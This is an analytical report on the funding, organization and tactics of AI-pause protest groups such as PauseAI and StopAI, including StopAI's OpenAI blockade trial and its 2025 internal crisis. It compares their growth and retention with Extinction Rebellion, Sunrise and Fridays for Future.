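PauseAI UK had to find donors quickly, and it raised about £5,000 in the first weeks after its public appeal. In a later appeal on Manifund, it said that it had raised around £13,000 in two months and had enough money for about three months if it kept spending to a minimum. Donations averaged £6,500 a month and costs were about £8,300, so individual donors were covering more than three-quarters of the budget. However, first appeals usually reach an organization's keenest supporters and are hard to repeat.

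PauseAI UK and PauseAI Global also competed for the same donors, as both published long appeals on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2026. Chapters that raise money from local businesses, families or their own members would add to the federation's total income, but chapters that rely on the same few websites may mostly shift donations from one group to another.

PauseAI France was the first chapter to support itself, but its members' dues alone are unlikely to cover its staff's salaries. A hundred members would each have to give €400 a year to pay for one €40,000 job. The chapter probably has larger donors too, so other chapters can't expect to become self-sufficient just by charging a membership fee.

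### Three budgets for PauseAI Global

In mid-2026, PauseAI Global told donors what it would do at three levels of funding:

| Annual budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The existing executive team and two training conferences a year |
| About $1 million | Directors of operations, policy and fundraising; two regional organizers; start-up money for chapters; expansion in Asia |
| About $3.5 million | Five regional organizers; senior lobbying staff in places such as Britain and the EU; a content team; a chief of staff; paid advertising campaigns; about ten times as much money for chapters |

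The smallest budget, which PauseAI's leaders call survival, is about 50% higher than the organization's average so far. It would mainly keep the central organization running. Most of the help they promise chapters begins at $1 million, so under the survival budget a volunteer in a new national group would get little from PauseAI Global beyond the conferences, the website and the coaching.

Under the older roadmap, €200,000 in funding would have paid for people to work on social media, video and web design. Only funding of €1.2 million or more would have paid for talented people to lead chapters. By 2026, however, PauseAI Global wanted regional organizers before a content team.

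Fournes is at least 80% confident that ten times the resources would let PauseAI build a large and effective movement in under two years. Ten times its past average would be about $2 million a year, which falls between the two larger budgets. The forecast is confident for an organization that has never spent close to that much, and fast growth would put a lot of strain on the three executives who would have to hire and manage the new staff.

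### What happened to the October deadline

In mid-2026, Fournes said that PauseAI Global had just learned of a significant donation that should keep it funded for two more months. At the $25,000 a month the group needs to survive, the donation would be worth about $50,000 and would move the deadline from October to around December. Fournes said that if money ran low, PauseAI Global would go back to being run by volunteers.

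PauseAI Global doesn't seem to have announced a closure or a return to volunteers since then. Fournes later publicly urged people who work in AI safety to drop everything and contact journalists and politicians, and described existing organizations as short of capacity. The British and French chapters organized marches in November, but they were raising their own money by then, so the marches don't show that PauseAI Global had solved its funding problem.

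PauseAI began with volunteers, so running on volunteers again wouldn't necessarily end the federation. But PauseAI Global has since taken on duties that are hard to do in one's spare time, such as coaching every chapter each month and managing the chapter heads it employs.

### Are grassroots groups underfunded?

Other organizations that work on AI risk have far more money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Coefficient Giving also gave the research institute Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*. Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards, had raised over $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group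 Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That $20 million is more than 30 times PauseAI Global's three-year budget.

These comparisons show that the pause groups are small, but not that they are underfunded. A group is underfunded if another dollar would do more good there than elsewhere, and a group that costs little to run can still be a poor use of money.

In November 2026, Gates argued that grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded part of AI safety, given how urgent it is and how much it could achieve. Gates said the chance to slow AI down may be short, so groups need money within weeks instead of months, but also that moving money and turning it into results takes time. Both points can be true if groups must hire and train organizers before a crisis, because a grant that arrives during one will come too late to do much.

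There's some evidence for this. PauseAI Global had more newcomers than it could take in, and an applicant to start an American group waited over a month for an answer. A paid organizer could plausibly have put more of these people to work. But turnout at PauseAI UK's London marches grew sharply during 2026, even though the chapter was struggling to pay its bills. With more money, the chapter might have kept more of the people who marched.

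Part of the shortage comes from charity law and funders' rules. Elmore argued in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that political organizations can't get money from many common charitable sources, so small gifts are more useful to them. American charities can lobby only within limits, and donors can't deduct gifts to the kind of nonprofit that may lobby freely. Gates thinks grassroots groups of both kinds lack money, so tax status can't be the whole explanation.

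Some supporters suspect a conflict of interest. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, and Elmore thought the people who choose its grants might favour the industry more than they realized. A commenter who seemed to know the fund well replied that Tallinn generally doesn't vote on grants and leaves the choice to others for mostly unrelated reasons. The fund had supported PauseAI US before, so it evidently had no rule against paying for protests.

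Elmore has also blamed the culture of effective altruism. In the discussion of *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that early effective altruists would have embraced grassroots advocacy for AI safety, but those today want to help build AI. A reader who thought her work important objected that she was generalizing about a whole community and seemed unwilling to let that community persuade her.

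### Why some donors hold back

The potential donor who was put off by PauseAI's absence from the United States and China otherwise thought its strategy was close to the best available. They roughly guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if American politicians, rather than Australian ones, started it. Australian volunteers replied that countries outside the US-China rivalry could propose terms that neither power would see as surrender, and that they had no way to lobby Congress themselves. Both replies are reasonable, but the volunteers' inability to lobby Congress is a better argument for volunteering in Australia than for sending money there.

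The obvious alternative is PauseAI US, which says it has held 194 meetings with lawmakers. Kasten refused to give it anything while Elmore was in charge. Another commenter read her posts and concluded that someone who challenges people for working at AI companies is probably useful. That commenter also wanted to support groups that wouldn't soon be "inundated with Anthropic money", and thought PauseAI US was a good candidate because Elmore was hostile to Anthropic.

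PauseAI's reputation worries some of its supporters. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, considered PauseAI well worth funding but noted that a Future of Life Institute statement against superintelligence had attracted much more support than PauseAI's similar one. Fournes answered that the institute spent $17 million in 2024 and could reach far more people. He also accepted that some prominent scientists keep their distance from PauseAI to protect a moderate position. More money would help PauseAI reach more people but probably wouldn't win over those scientists.

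*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* also drew a warning, passed on by a commenter, that more skilled political operators could take over the movement once PauseAI's organizers had gathered a great deal of public support. AI companies might set up a sham safety body, win it an exemption from the treaty, and carry on while everyone else had to stop. The commenter compared this to the American railway regulator of the late nineteenth century, which may have ended up protecting the railways from competition.

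The same commenter still favoured campaigning for a halt, and others replied that public anger about AI is growing whether or not PauseAI exists. The warning is therefore more useful as advice on how to spend money than as a reason not to donate. Hiring a policy director who could spot a bad exemption in a draft treaty would be a sensible precaution, but PauseAI does not yet have one.

*What are some criticisms of PauseAI* includes a harsher view, that PauseAI copies the climate movement without understanding why it worked. The critic argues that climate activists could point to a scientific consensus that AI protesters lack, so blocking an AI company's office only makes the protesters look like cranks. The point about consensus is fair, but the example of blocking an office fits StopAI better, because PauseAI's protests are legal and it presents them as a way to show how many people care.

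Donors also find it hard to tell what their money achieves. In the discussion of *One year of PauseAI UK*, a commenter who wanted the chapter funded asked how many politicians had come to its film screening in Parliament. Miller answered that two members of Parliament, one lord and four or five staff had come.

The commenter also estimated a 0.5% chance that PauseAI UK would one day lead a march of a million people and push the prime minister into negotiating a pause. This is the product of a 50% chance that protests would keep doubling, a 10% chance of an AI disaster that alarmed the public, and a 10% chance that the government would then act.

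Miller objected that the last two chances aren't independent, because a government is much more likely to act after a disaster. Miller put the chance of a disaster at 30%. If the government then had, say, a 50% chance of acting, the total would be 7.5%, fifteen times the commenter's figure. A donor's money would account for only part of that, since Miller expects PauseAI to continue in some form without funding. A donor needs to know how much larger the protests would be with paid organizers. The London turnout figures can't show that, because nobody knows how many people would have come without paid organizers.

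## StopAI and other small groups

About 20 people come to StopAI's press conferences in San Francisco, and about as many volunteers give PauseAI UK more than three hours a month behind the scenes. StopAI asks far more of its people than PauseAI UK does. Both of StopAI's founders moved to California for the campaign, and several members have faced criminal charges.

### The break with PauseAI

Guido Reichstadter, who had led PauseAI's volunteer mass-mobilization team, already had a long record of civil disobedience. Goldman reports that Reichstadter climbed a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, and the two bonded over the idea of direct action, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). StopAI grew out of that friendship and an informal "No AGI" hashtag on social media.

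Both sides say they split over illegal direct action, an issue that had already divided Britain's anti-nuclear campaigners in 1960. PauseAI told Transformer that its leaders had not allowed the two men to take such action. The accounts differ on who ended the relationship. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out," whereas in UnHerd's account the pair found that they wanted to do something PauseAI forbade and started a group to do it. Both versions may be accurate, since people told to give up a tactic they think essential are probably close to leaving anyway.

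Elmore also ran only the American organization. PauseAI's international website still listed Reichstadter as a team leader in October 2024, the month StopAI began blockading OpenAI, though the list may have been out of date. PauseAI US later said that it had not worked with StopAI since StopAI was founded. Transformer found that PauseAI had organized a protest with Kirchner at some point in 2024, which conflicts with that statement only if StopAI already existed when the protest was organized.

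### What StopAI wants and how it hopes to get it

StopAI's proposal calls on governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4 and permanently ban new ones. It would also ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and create a federal agency whose staff must believe that controlling a superhuman AI is impossible. Many PauseAI members could not agree to these demands, because they use chatbots and hope that researchers will solve the safety problem. StopAI therefore has fewer people to recruit from, and asking them to risk arrest reduces the number further.

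One of the proposal's two theories of how to win relies on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. StopAI summarizes the research as showing that peaceful movements usually succeed once 3.5% of a country's population takes part. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. Chenoweth mostly studied campaigns to overthrow governments or end occupations, so the figure may not apply to a campaign for a new law. StopAI says it cites the number only to show how powerful peaceful protest can be, but it also calls reaching 3.5% its plan.

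StopAI thinks a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI offices and data centres. It points to Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and demanded an end to new oil and gas licences. The Labour government elected in 2024 adopted that policy, but Labour had promised it before the election, and it is hard to say how much the roadblocks contributed.

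### What a blockade costs the people in it

On 22 February 2025, StopAI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. The protesters refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain. The office was closed that Saturday, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, so the blockade can't have held up much work.

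The protesters could have avoided prosecution by moving, but they wanted a trial. Reichstadter, Kirchner and a third defendant, Wynd Kaufmyn, admitted obstructing OpenAI and planned to use the trial to publicize the danger of AI. Kaufmyn's lawyer intended to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. StopAI said that a jury would consider for the first time whether AI threatened humanity with extinction.

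Only Kaufmyn had stood trial in San Francisco by mid-2026. She is retired after more than 40 years at City College of San Francisco, where she mostly taught computing. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified at the trial, but the jury convicted her on all four misdemeanor counts. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, the judge then dismissed the count of interfering with a business on First Amendment grounds. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

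She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. A PauseAI UK volunteer who gives three hours a month would take about three and a half years to reach that total.

Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August 2026, almost 18 months after the blockade. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that she is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. She may be the first to serve a sentence for one, but Reichstadter was in a San Francisco jail in December 2025, when police accused him of breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

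These delays and court orders are a serious problem for StopAI's second theory. A small group can barricade a door once, but its members may then face months of hearings and a ban on returning. To blockade the same company every month, StopAI would have to keep finding people with no pending charges, so it would need to be much larger than the theory assumes.

Reichstadter left two teenage children in Miami to move to Oakland, and told KQED that he was away from them because he wanted to guarantee them a future. In September 2025 he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, demanding that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him and call for an end to the development of AI. He got no answer and ended the strike after 30 days because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down.

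Few people can do any of this. In his study of Freedom Summer, McAdam used the term "biographical availability" for freedom from commitments that make activism harder, such as a full-time job, a marriage or children. Kaufmyn had retired, while Reichstadter had such commitments and left them.

### Who decides, and who holds the money

For its first year or so, StopAI was mostly a few people who had lived together in a house in West Oakland. In a July 2025 press release, StopAI (2025) listed co-founders Reichstadter, Kirchner and Derek Allen as its contacts. Valerie Sizemore, one of the five co-leaders who later ran the group, also dealt with the press, and Kaufmyn was a lead organizer. Gazetteer SF calls the group loosely organized, and StopAI doesn't seem to have published rules for choosing its leaders or settling disputes between them.

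StopAI has also said little about its money. Its account of the November 2025 dispute implies that Kirchner could not spend the group's funds without another member's agreement. This is a sensible precaution, but in a group this small, whoever has to refuse a request for money may be a friend, housemate or fellow defendant of the person asking.

### The crisis of November 2025

In early November 2025, someone working on the legal defence of StopAI members served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, and the story made national news. The defendants then arranged to speak to reporters outside the courthouse at 8 a.m. on 21 November, before a hearing.

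Kirchner did not come to the hearing. StopAI said he had recently assaulted another of its leaders in a dispute over access to the group's funds and had talked of abandoning nonviolence. It said it had expelled him and warned the authorities and AI companies that he might be dangerous. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices the same day.

| What happened, or is said to have happened | Basis |
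|---|---|
| Kirchner missed a court hearing on 21 November, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest | KQED's court reporting |
| OpenAI locked down its offices that day | Press reports |
| Kirchner assaulted another StopAI leader | StopAI's allegation |
| He spoke of giving up nonviolence | StopAI's allegation |
| He threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people" | People who called the police |
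| He might be armed | A police warning |
| He was no longer part of StopAI | StopAI, and a post by Kirchner himself |

Transformer wrote that the alleged victim had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons. The StopAI post quoted by KQED says that Kirchner's behaviour made members "fear that he might procure a weapon", but does not allege that he tried to buy one.

Techdirt cites a report from early December that police were still searching for him. Goldman reported in April 2026 that he was still missing, and nobody in StopAI had seen him by the time of Kaufmyn's trial, so he had not answered the allegations in court. When a reporter asked about him before the trial, Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and begged him to get in touch, saying, "We're worried about you and we really care about you."

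### Who left and who stayed

StopAI says it removed two founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter, in 2025. Kirchner clearly left, but it is much less certain that Reichstadter did. UnHerd reported that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes but kept ties with the group. If that is right, he was no longer a member when he went on hunger strike, although the press generally treated the strike as StopAI's. He spoke beside Kaufmyn at the courthouse in November. In mid-2026, he was on the steps of City Hall with StopAI before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* described him as currently affiliated with the group.

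He may have kept his friends in the group after losing his say in its decisions. He also had good reason to turn up, because he and Kaufmyn had been arrested at the same blockade. But a reporter or police officer would have found it hard to tell whether StopAI was responsible for what he did next.

StopAI survived the loss of two of its three named co-founders within a few months. About 20 people attended its press conference before the trial, and about 20 came after the sentence. These may not have been the same people, and StopAI hasn't published figures showing how many of its 2025 members stayed.

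Kaufmyn said after her sentencing that StopAI was turning from AI executives to elected officials, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". The group had begun demonstrating outside City Hall, and she hoped to win over the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she knew from her years as a union organizer. By its march on 14 November 2026, StopAI's approach to politicians had therefore become more like PauseAI US's, though it still wanted a permanent ban.

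### Why small, committed groups fall out

StopAI's early members had shared a house, and some were involved in the same court case. Members of a city group that meets twice a month can avoid one another after a quarrel, but someone who wanted to leave StopAI might have had to find a new home and would still have had to see the others at the next hearing. Under those conditions, people may stay in a group long after they have stopped getting on, and a disagreement about money or tactics can spread to everything else they share.

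The group's beliefs add to the pressure. Kaufmyn told KQED that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. People who believe this can't easily agree to try one person's tactic this year and another's the next. When a blockade fails to stop a company, the group can conclude that it needs more people or stronger measures. StopAI has pledged in writing never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does, but a member can still argue that the pledge no longer applies.

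StopAI also has no parent organization to ask for help, whereas a PauseAI chapter in trouble can go to the organizing director. It has made enemies of many possible allies too. In February 2025 a StopAI protester got on stage at an effective altruism conference and accused a speaker, who chaired the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, of being a murderer. In April another protester from the group shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists warning about AI. One of StopAI's best-known supporters, the writer Émile Torres, is a fierce critic of the AI safety field. StopAI is therefore unlikely to get advice or money from that field.

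One advantage of this closeness was that, by StopAI's account, people who knew Kirchner well noticed he had changed and went to the authorities before anyone at OpenAI was hurt. A large, open group may know much less about each member. The suspect in the April 2026 attack had also joined StopAI's public forum, where he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after being told it would. The rule kept violent talk off the forum, but StopAI had no further contact with him there.

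### What do the blockades achieve?

Reichstadter defends the blockades by saying they drew attention around the world and led to Altman's subpoena. A handful of people certainly got more press than a legal protest of the same size would have. After the April attack, Sizemore told Goldman that StopAI's work mattered all the more because it gives frightened people "something other than violence to do". David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, also urged people to take nonviolent direct action when he spoke at StopAI's press conference before the trial.

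The results so far are mixed at best. A judge threw out the subpoena in December 2025, though Kaufmyn's lawyers hoped to issue it again. Only one news outlet, Gazetteer SF, came to the press conference before the trial. Kaufmyn blamed this partly on getting less than a week's notice of her court date. The jury heard one of the most respected advocates of the view that AI is dangerous make that case, but still found Kaufmyn guilty. She said the verdict "really made me disappointed in humans."

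Some of the attention also harmed other groups. When Kirchner's disappearance made national news, PauseAI US had to explain that it had no connection to StopAI.

Sizemore's argument is harder to test, because nobody can count the people who would have turned to violence without a peaceful group to join. Some angry people plausibly calm down when they have comrades and a plan. But if the plan keeps failing, a few may become angrier, and StopAI's members had reason to fear that this had happened to Kirchner. StopAI could strengthen Sizemore's case by offering newcomers more activities that don't involve arrest, like its demonstrations at City Hall.

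### Pull the Plug

Pull the Plug, in Britain, has stayed small and doesn't ask anyone to go to jail. Its website lists a team of five, each with a defined job such as fundraising, media or running the website. The group raises money from memberships, foundations and individual donors.

Pull the Plug also wants the government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and make binding decisions. Someone who fears for their job and someone who objects to a local data centre could both support that without believing that AI will kill everyone. If the government refuses, the group says it will set up an assembly itself, although it could not make the results binding.

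The team looks for existing campaigns against data centres and offers them help. It also prepares training for people who want to run their own actions, including at universities. It holds big marches with partners, and marched with PauseAI UK in February and with Extinction Rebellion on 5 December 2026.

Pull the Plug's five people would have struggled to fill a London street without other groups, but the group can't tell from such a crowd how many supporters it has, because many of the marchers were presumably members of Extinction Rebellion. A membership total would be a better guide, but Pull the Plug doesn't publish one.

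### The October walkout

The American coalition behind the walkout of 20 October 2026 relied even more on partners. Several climate activists, civil rights leaders and national union leaders founded its organizer, Irreplaceable, which launched that August. By October it had rallies in 50 cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). PauseAI US took more than two years to reach a similar number of local groups, counting those that may since have folded.

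Irreplaceable could move so fast because other organizations had already recruited people. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* names 18 partners, including the nurses' union National Nurses United, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, the consumer group Public Citizen and Women's March. Only a few, such as Humans in Control and Evitable, work mainly on AI. Neither PauseAI nor StopAI is listed, though StopAI had links to two partners. Sizemore described Evitable as loosely affiliated with StopAI, and in March StopAI joined a protest called Stop the AI Race, which is also the name of another partner.

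The walkout had many partners, but KQED counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, hardly more than StopAI draws by itself. If all 50 places had drawn the same number, about 1,200 people would have taken part nationwide, not many more than the higher estimates for PauseAI UK's single march a month later. But other rallies may have been much larger, and a Tuesday walkout is harder to join than a Saturday march.

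The nurses and climate activists who came to these rallies already belonged to organizations with their own meetings and priorities. Those organizations can call their members out again without training a new local leader in every city. But if they go back to campaigning on hospital staffing or fossil fuels, Irreplaceable will have to find its own volunteers in those cities, as PauseAI US has been doing since 2024.

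## Comparison with young climate organizations

PauseAI turned three and a half in November 2026. Extinction Rebellion formed in Britain in May 2018 and Fridays for Future began that August, so both reached that age in the winter of 2021–22. The Sunrise Movement, an American youth organization, launched in 2017 and reached it around the end of 2020. All three peaked well before that age. A fair comparison needs their size at the peak, which shows how fast a young movement can grow, and their size at three and a half, which shows how much of the growth lasted.

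Comparisons also have to use the same units for both movements. Extinction Rebellion's local groups in Britain are comparable with PauseAI UK's local groups, not with PauseAI's fifteen or so national groups. Sunrise is best compared with PauseAI US. Subscribing to emails does not make someone an active volunteer, whether in a climate group or in PauseAI.

### Extinction Rebellion's self-organizing groups

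Anyone who accepts Extinction Rebellion's ten principles, which include nonviolence, can protest in its name. *Is Extinction Rebellion's Structure Fit for Purpose?* (Shadijanova, 2023) describes self-run local groups and groups for people with something in common, such as doctors. A national team of working groups handles matters such as strategy. Nobody has to apply to join, and there is no central list of members. One former activist recalled that people could pick a day and act without consulting anybody. By contrast, the founders of a PauseAI national group now have to write a strategy and sign an agreement first.

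Gardner, Carvalho and Valenstain (2022), in *Spreading rebellion?*, traced the spread of Extinction Rebellion groups by checking when each one opened a Facebook page. Ten appeared worldwide in October 2018. On the last day of that month, more than 1,000 people gathered in London's Parliament Square to declare a rebellion, and 131 groups appeared in November. Another surge came in May 2019, after protesters occupied several sites in central London for 11 days. By June 2021, Extinction Rebellion had 1,265 registered groups in 79 countries, including 420 in the UK.

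Extinction Rebellion drew about as many people to its launch, five months after it formed, as PauseAI UK drew to its biggest march after three and a half years. Extinction Rebellion also had far more local groups. Gardner and colleagues could not tell which of its 420 groups in Britain had gone dormant, so the fairest comparison is with the number of groups PauseAI US says it has founded, which is more than 50 in a country with five times Britain's population.

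Extinction Rebellion has no membership list, so arrests give the firmest count of its committed activists. Police arrested 1,076 people during the April 2019 protests, according to *A New Climate Movement?* (Saunders, Doherty and Hayes, 2020). PauseAI UK had only about 100 reliable participants in mid-2026, even though it didn't ask them to risk a criminal record.

Extinction Rebellion says it has no paid staff, though in 2023 about 3% of its volunteers received help with living costs. Its *Finance and Fundraising* puts spending on basic activities at around £500,000 a year, which is five times what PauseAI UK costs. The figure is undated, and the organization may have spent much more at its peak. But a campaign with hundreds of groups and no salaries can run on a modest budget.

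### Sunrise's hubs and national staff

Sunrise combined local groups, called hubs, with a strong national office. Brazzell (2021) writes in *Building Structure Shapes* that any three people could form a hub once they had taken part in an action and some training. National staff ran campaigns for the Green New Deal, a programme of public investment in clean energy and jobs, and each hub chose whether to join.

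Sunrise was still small after a year and a half. On 13 November 2018, 200 of its activists sat in at the office of Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives. Two co-founders recall in *Understanding Sunrise, Part 2* (Jaye and Lawrence 2022) that this was close to the whole active leadership and that Sunrise had no more than about 20 hubs. A week later, supporters held over 100 local actions. In December, 1,500 people joined another round of sit-ins, and by spring Sunrise had hundreds of hubs.

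Just before its breakthrough sit-in, Sunrise had fewer local groups than PauseAI US says it has founded, so the pause groups' current size is weak evidence that they will stay small. However, PauseAI has already existed for more than twice as long as Sunrise had before the sit-in.

Sunrise had also worked out in advance how to turn a surge of interest into new hubs, using online support teams, mass calls and ready-made guides. By contrast, in mid-2026 PauseAI had more newcomers than it could take in.

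Most of Sunrise's money arrived after the breakthrough. Sunrise employed about a dozen people in 2018, more than 50 in 2019 and more than 100 in 2020, according to Lawrence and Jaye's *Understanding Sunrise*. InfluenceWatch's *Sunrise Movement*, a profile on a conservative watchdog site, reports that Sunrise had raised about $1 million by December 2018. Its hubs therefore multiplied before its payroll did, which counts against the view that grassroots groups can't grow until donors fund them. But $1 million in under two years was roughly twice PauseAI US's annual revenue, and it helped support more than 70 young people who worked for Sunrise during the 2018 election campaign.

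In 2021, at about four years old, Sunrise had 336 hubs, 233,000 email subscribers and nearly 7,000 members who had recently taken part in its more demanding actions. That is about 21 active members per hub and about 3% of the email list. If 3% of the 20,000 people who signed up to PauseAI UK during its September 2026 surge became equally active, the group would gain 600 active members, several times the number it could rely on before.

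### Fridays for Future and the school strike

Fridays for Future is even more loosely organized. In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, a Swedish teenager, began sitting outside parliament in Stockholm instead of going to school. Pupils in other countries copied her, usually on Fridays, and the movement took its name from a hashtag. Pupils could take part by walking out with their friends, without first finding an organization.

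Wahlström, Sommer and colleagues surveyed strikers in 13 European cities in March 2019 for *Fridays For Future*. About a third of the school students said someone had personally invited them. Of these, 70% had been invited by a friend and about half by a schoolmate. Nearly three-quarters of all school students had invited someone else, and fewer than 3% came alone, compared with about 20% of adults.

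Schools therefore did much of what PauseAI's onboarding volunteers do through individual calls. People who worry about AI have no similar place where they meet every day. University computing departments might come closest, since their students know one another and follow the subject, but many of those students also hope to work for AI companies.

More than 1.6 million people joined the March strikes. De Moor, Uba and colleagues report in *Protest for a future II* that the September strikes drew 7.6 million people to about 6,000 events in 185 countries. Many such figures come from organizers and may be too high. In Berlin, for example, organizers counted 270,000 people, while the researchers' range started at 100,000.

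Fridays for Future was only 13 months old at the time. *Protesting for the Future in Pandemic Contexts*, a report on its strikes in Vienna and Berlin, found that the pandemic reduced protest but did not stop it, so the 2019 totals are a poor guide to the group's size at three and a half years old. Fridays for Future is also a loose network, with no single payroll or budget to compare with PauseAI's.

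| Organization | Date and age | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction Rebellion UK | April 2019, 11 months | Thousands | People at the London occupations | Gardner and colleagues |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | April 2019, 11 months | 1,076 | People arrested in London | Saunders and colleagues |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | June 2021, 3 years | 420 | Registered local groups, active or not | Gardner and colleagues |
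| Extinction Rebellion UK | April 2023, nearly 5 years | None | Paid staff; 3% of volunteers got living expenses | Shadijanova |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | Undated | About £500,000 a year | Spending on basic activities, not income | Extinction Rebellion |
| Sunrise | December 2018, under 2 years | 1,500 | People at a round of sit-ins in Washington | Jaye and Lawrence |
| Sunrise | December 2018, under 2 years | About $1 million | All money raised since it began | InfluenceWatch |
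| Sunrise | 2020, about 3½ years | Over 100 | Paid staff | Lawrence and Jaye |
| Sunrise | 2021, about 4 years | 336 | Hubs of three or more people | Brazzell |
| Sunrise | 2021, about 4 years | Nearly 7,000 | Members in recent demanding actions | Brazzell |
| Fridays for Future | September 2019, 13 months | 7.6 million | People at about 6,000 events worldwide | de Moor and colleagues |

### First-time and returning protesters

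The climate groups brought in many people who had never protested before. In March 2019, 38% of the school students at Fridays for Future strikes were at their first demonstration, compared with about 10% of participants surveyed at earlier protests. Age explains part of the difference, since school students have had less time to attend protests. At Extinction Rebellion's London protests that year, 10% of participants were first-timers, about twice the share at climate marches in 2009 and 2010.

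Many Extinction Rebellion protesters also came back for later actions. Saunders and colleagues surveyed the movement's October 2019 protest and found that 69% of participants had been involved in its actions before. About 32% had been at the April protest, and 85% took part in a local group.

That last figure is not a retention rate, because it is a share of the October crowd, and retention is a share of the April crowd:

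share of April protesters who returned = share of the October crowd who had been there in April × (October crowd ÷ April crowd)

If the April and October crowds were the same size, about 32% of the April protesters returned in October. If the October crowd was half as big as the April one, 16% returned, and if it was twice as big, 63% did.

A fast-growing movement can keep most of its people and still look full of newcomers. At the September 2019 strikes in Berlin and Chemnitz, 63% of young people and 30% of adults had joined a Fridays for Future protest before. Organizers estimated that 1.4 million people took part across Germany. If even 30% had protested before, that would be 420,000 people, more than the estimated 300,000 who took part in March. Some of these returning protesters must have first joined at other strikes, and the two cities may not be typical, but the movement had evidently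 not lost most of its early supporters.

The same applies to PauseAI UK. If all 300 people at its February 2026 march had returned in November, they would have made up only 30% of a crowd of 1,000. PauseAI UK could estimate its retention by counting the crowd carefully at each march and asking a random sample of marchers whether they had come to the previous one.

Extinction Rebellion could still bring people back when it was nearly five years old. *Who Participated in the Big One?* (Saunders, Doherty and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of its four-day protest in April 2023. Two-thirds of participants had been to an Extinction Rebellion protest before, and 18% were at their first climate demonstration. Only 41% belonged to an Extinction Rebellion group, about half the share in October 2019. This doesn't prove that the groups had shrunk, because Extinction Rebellion was trying to attract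 outsiders by making the protest lawful and family-friendly and enlisting more than 200 other organizations to support it.

### What happened after the rapid growth

Extinction Rebellion had almost stopped forming new groups in Britain long before it reached PauseAI's present age. Of the British groups that Gardner and colleagues could date, 158 began between February and June 2019, and only nine between May 2020 and June 2021. The pandemic was one cause, but growth had already slowed by late 2019, and most places with enough willing people may have had a group by then.

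Hardy, a member of Extinction Rebellion, put the number of British groups at about 130 in *Extinction Rebellion's strategy for 2024*, 69% fewer than the 420 registered in 2021. Hardy may have counted only active groups, in which case some of the missing ones could have been dormant in 2021 too. Hardy also gave a worldwide total of 1,100. If both counts used the same definition, the number of groups outside Britain would have risen from 845 to 970 while the British number fell. More likely, somebody had removed defunct groups from the British list but not from the others.

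Sunrise Movement seems to have lost a similar share. Its undated sign-up page, *FIND your home in the movement*, advertises "100+ hubs", down from 336 in 2021. Most hubs now need at least five active members instead of three, so some of the fall is probably just a change in counting. But Jaye and Lawrence confirm that some hubs had dwindled and dissolved by March 2022.

They blame this partly on the methods that had made Sunrise grow. Newcomers loved its easy, centrally planned actions, but longer-standing members found them repetitive. In August 2019 the leaders considered a wave of local campaigns, which might have helped hubs last, but decided to stay focused on Congress. The pandemic and Bernie Sanders's defeat in the 2020 presidential primaries then ruined their plans, and many hubs had no local work to turn to. PauseAI's emailing tool and other quick actions could have the same weakness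 if chapters don't offer volunteers more demanding work later.

Sunrise also had a dispute over who held power. Trainers correctly told new members that hubs made their own decisions, but a steering committee of about ten people, seven of them founders, controlled the national campaigns, fundraising and press message. As volunteers learned how much the committee decided, they asked for a say in those decisions. The leaders set up committees to study the problem but wouldn't give up any authority.

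Pay caused resentment as well. In 2018 Sunrise housed its election workers together and gave them a small stipend. Some of its most dedicated organizers came out of these houses, but some of the workers were doing much the same job as salaried staff, and later groups of workers felt exploited. Sunrise closed the programme in 2019. PauseAI Global could face a milder version of this problem, since it has salaried executives, volunteers on small stipends, and others who may do as much work without pay.

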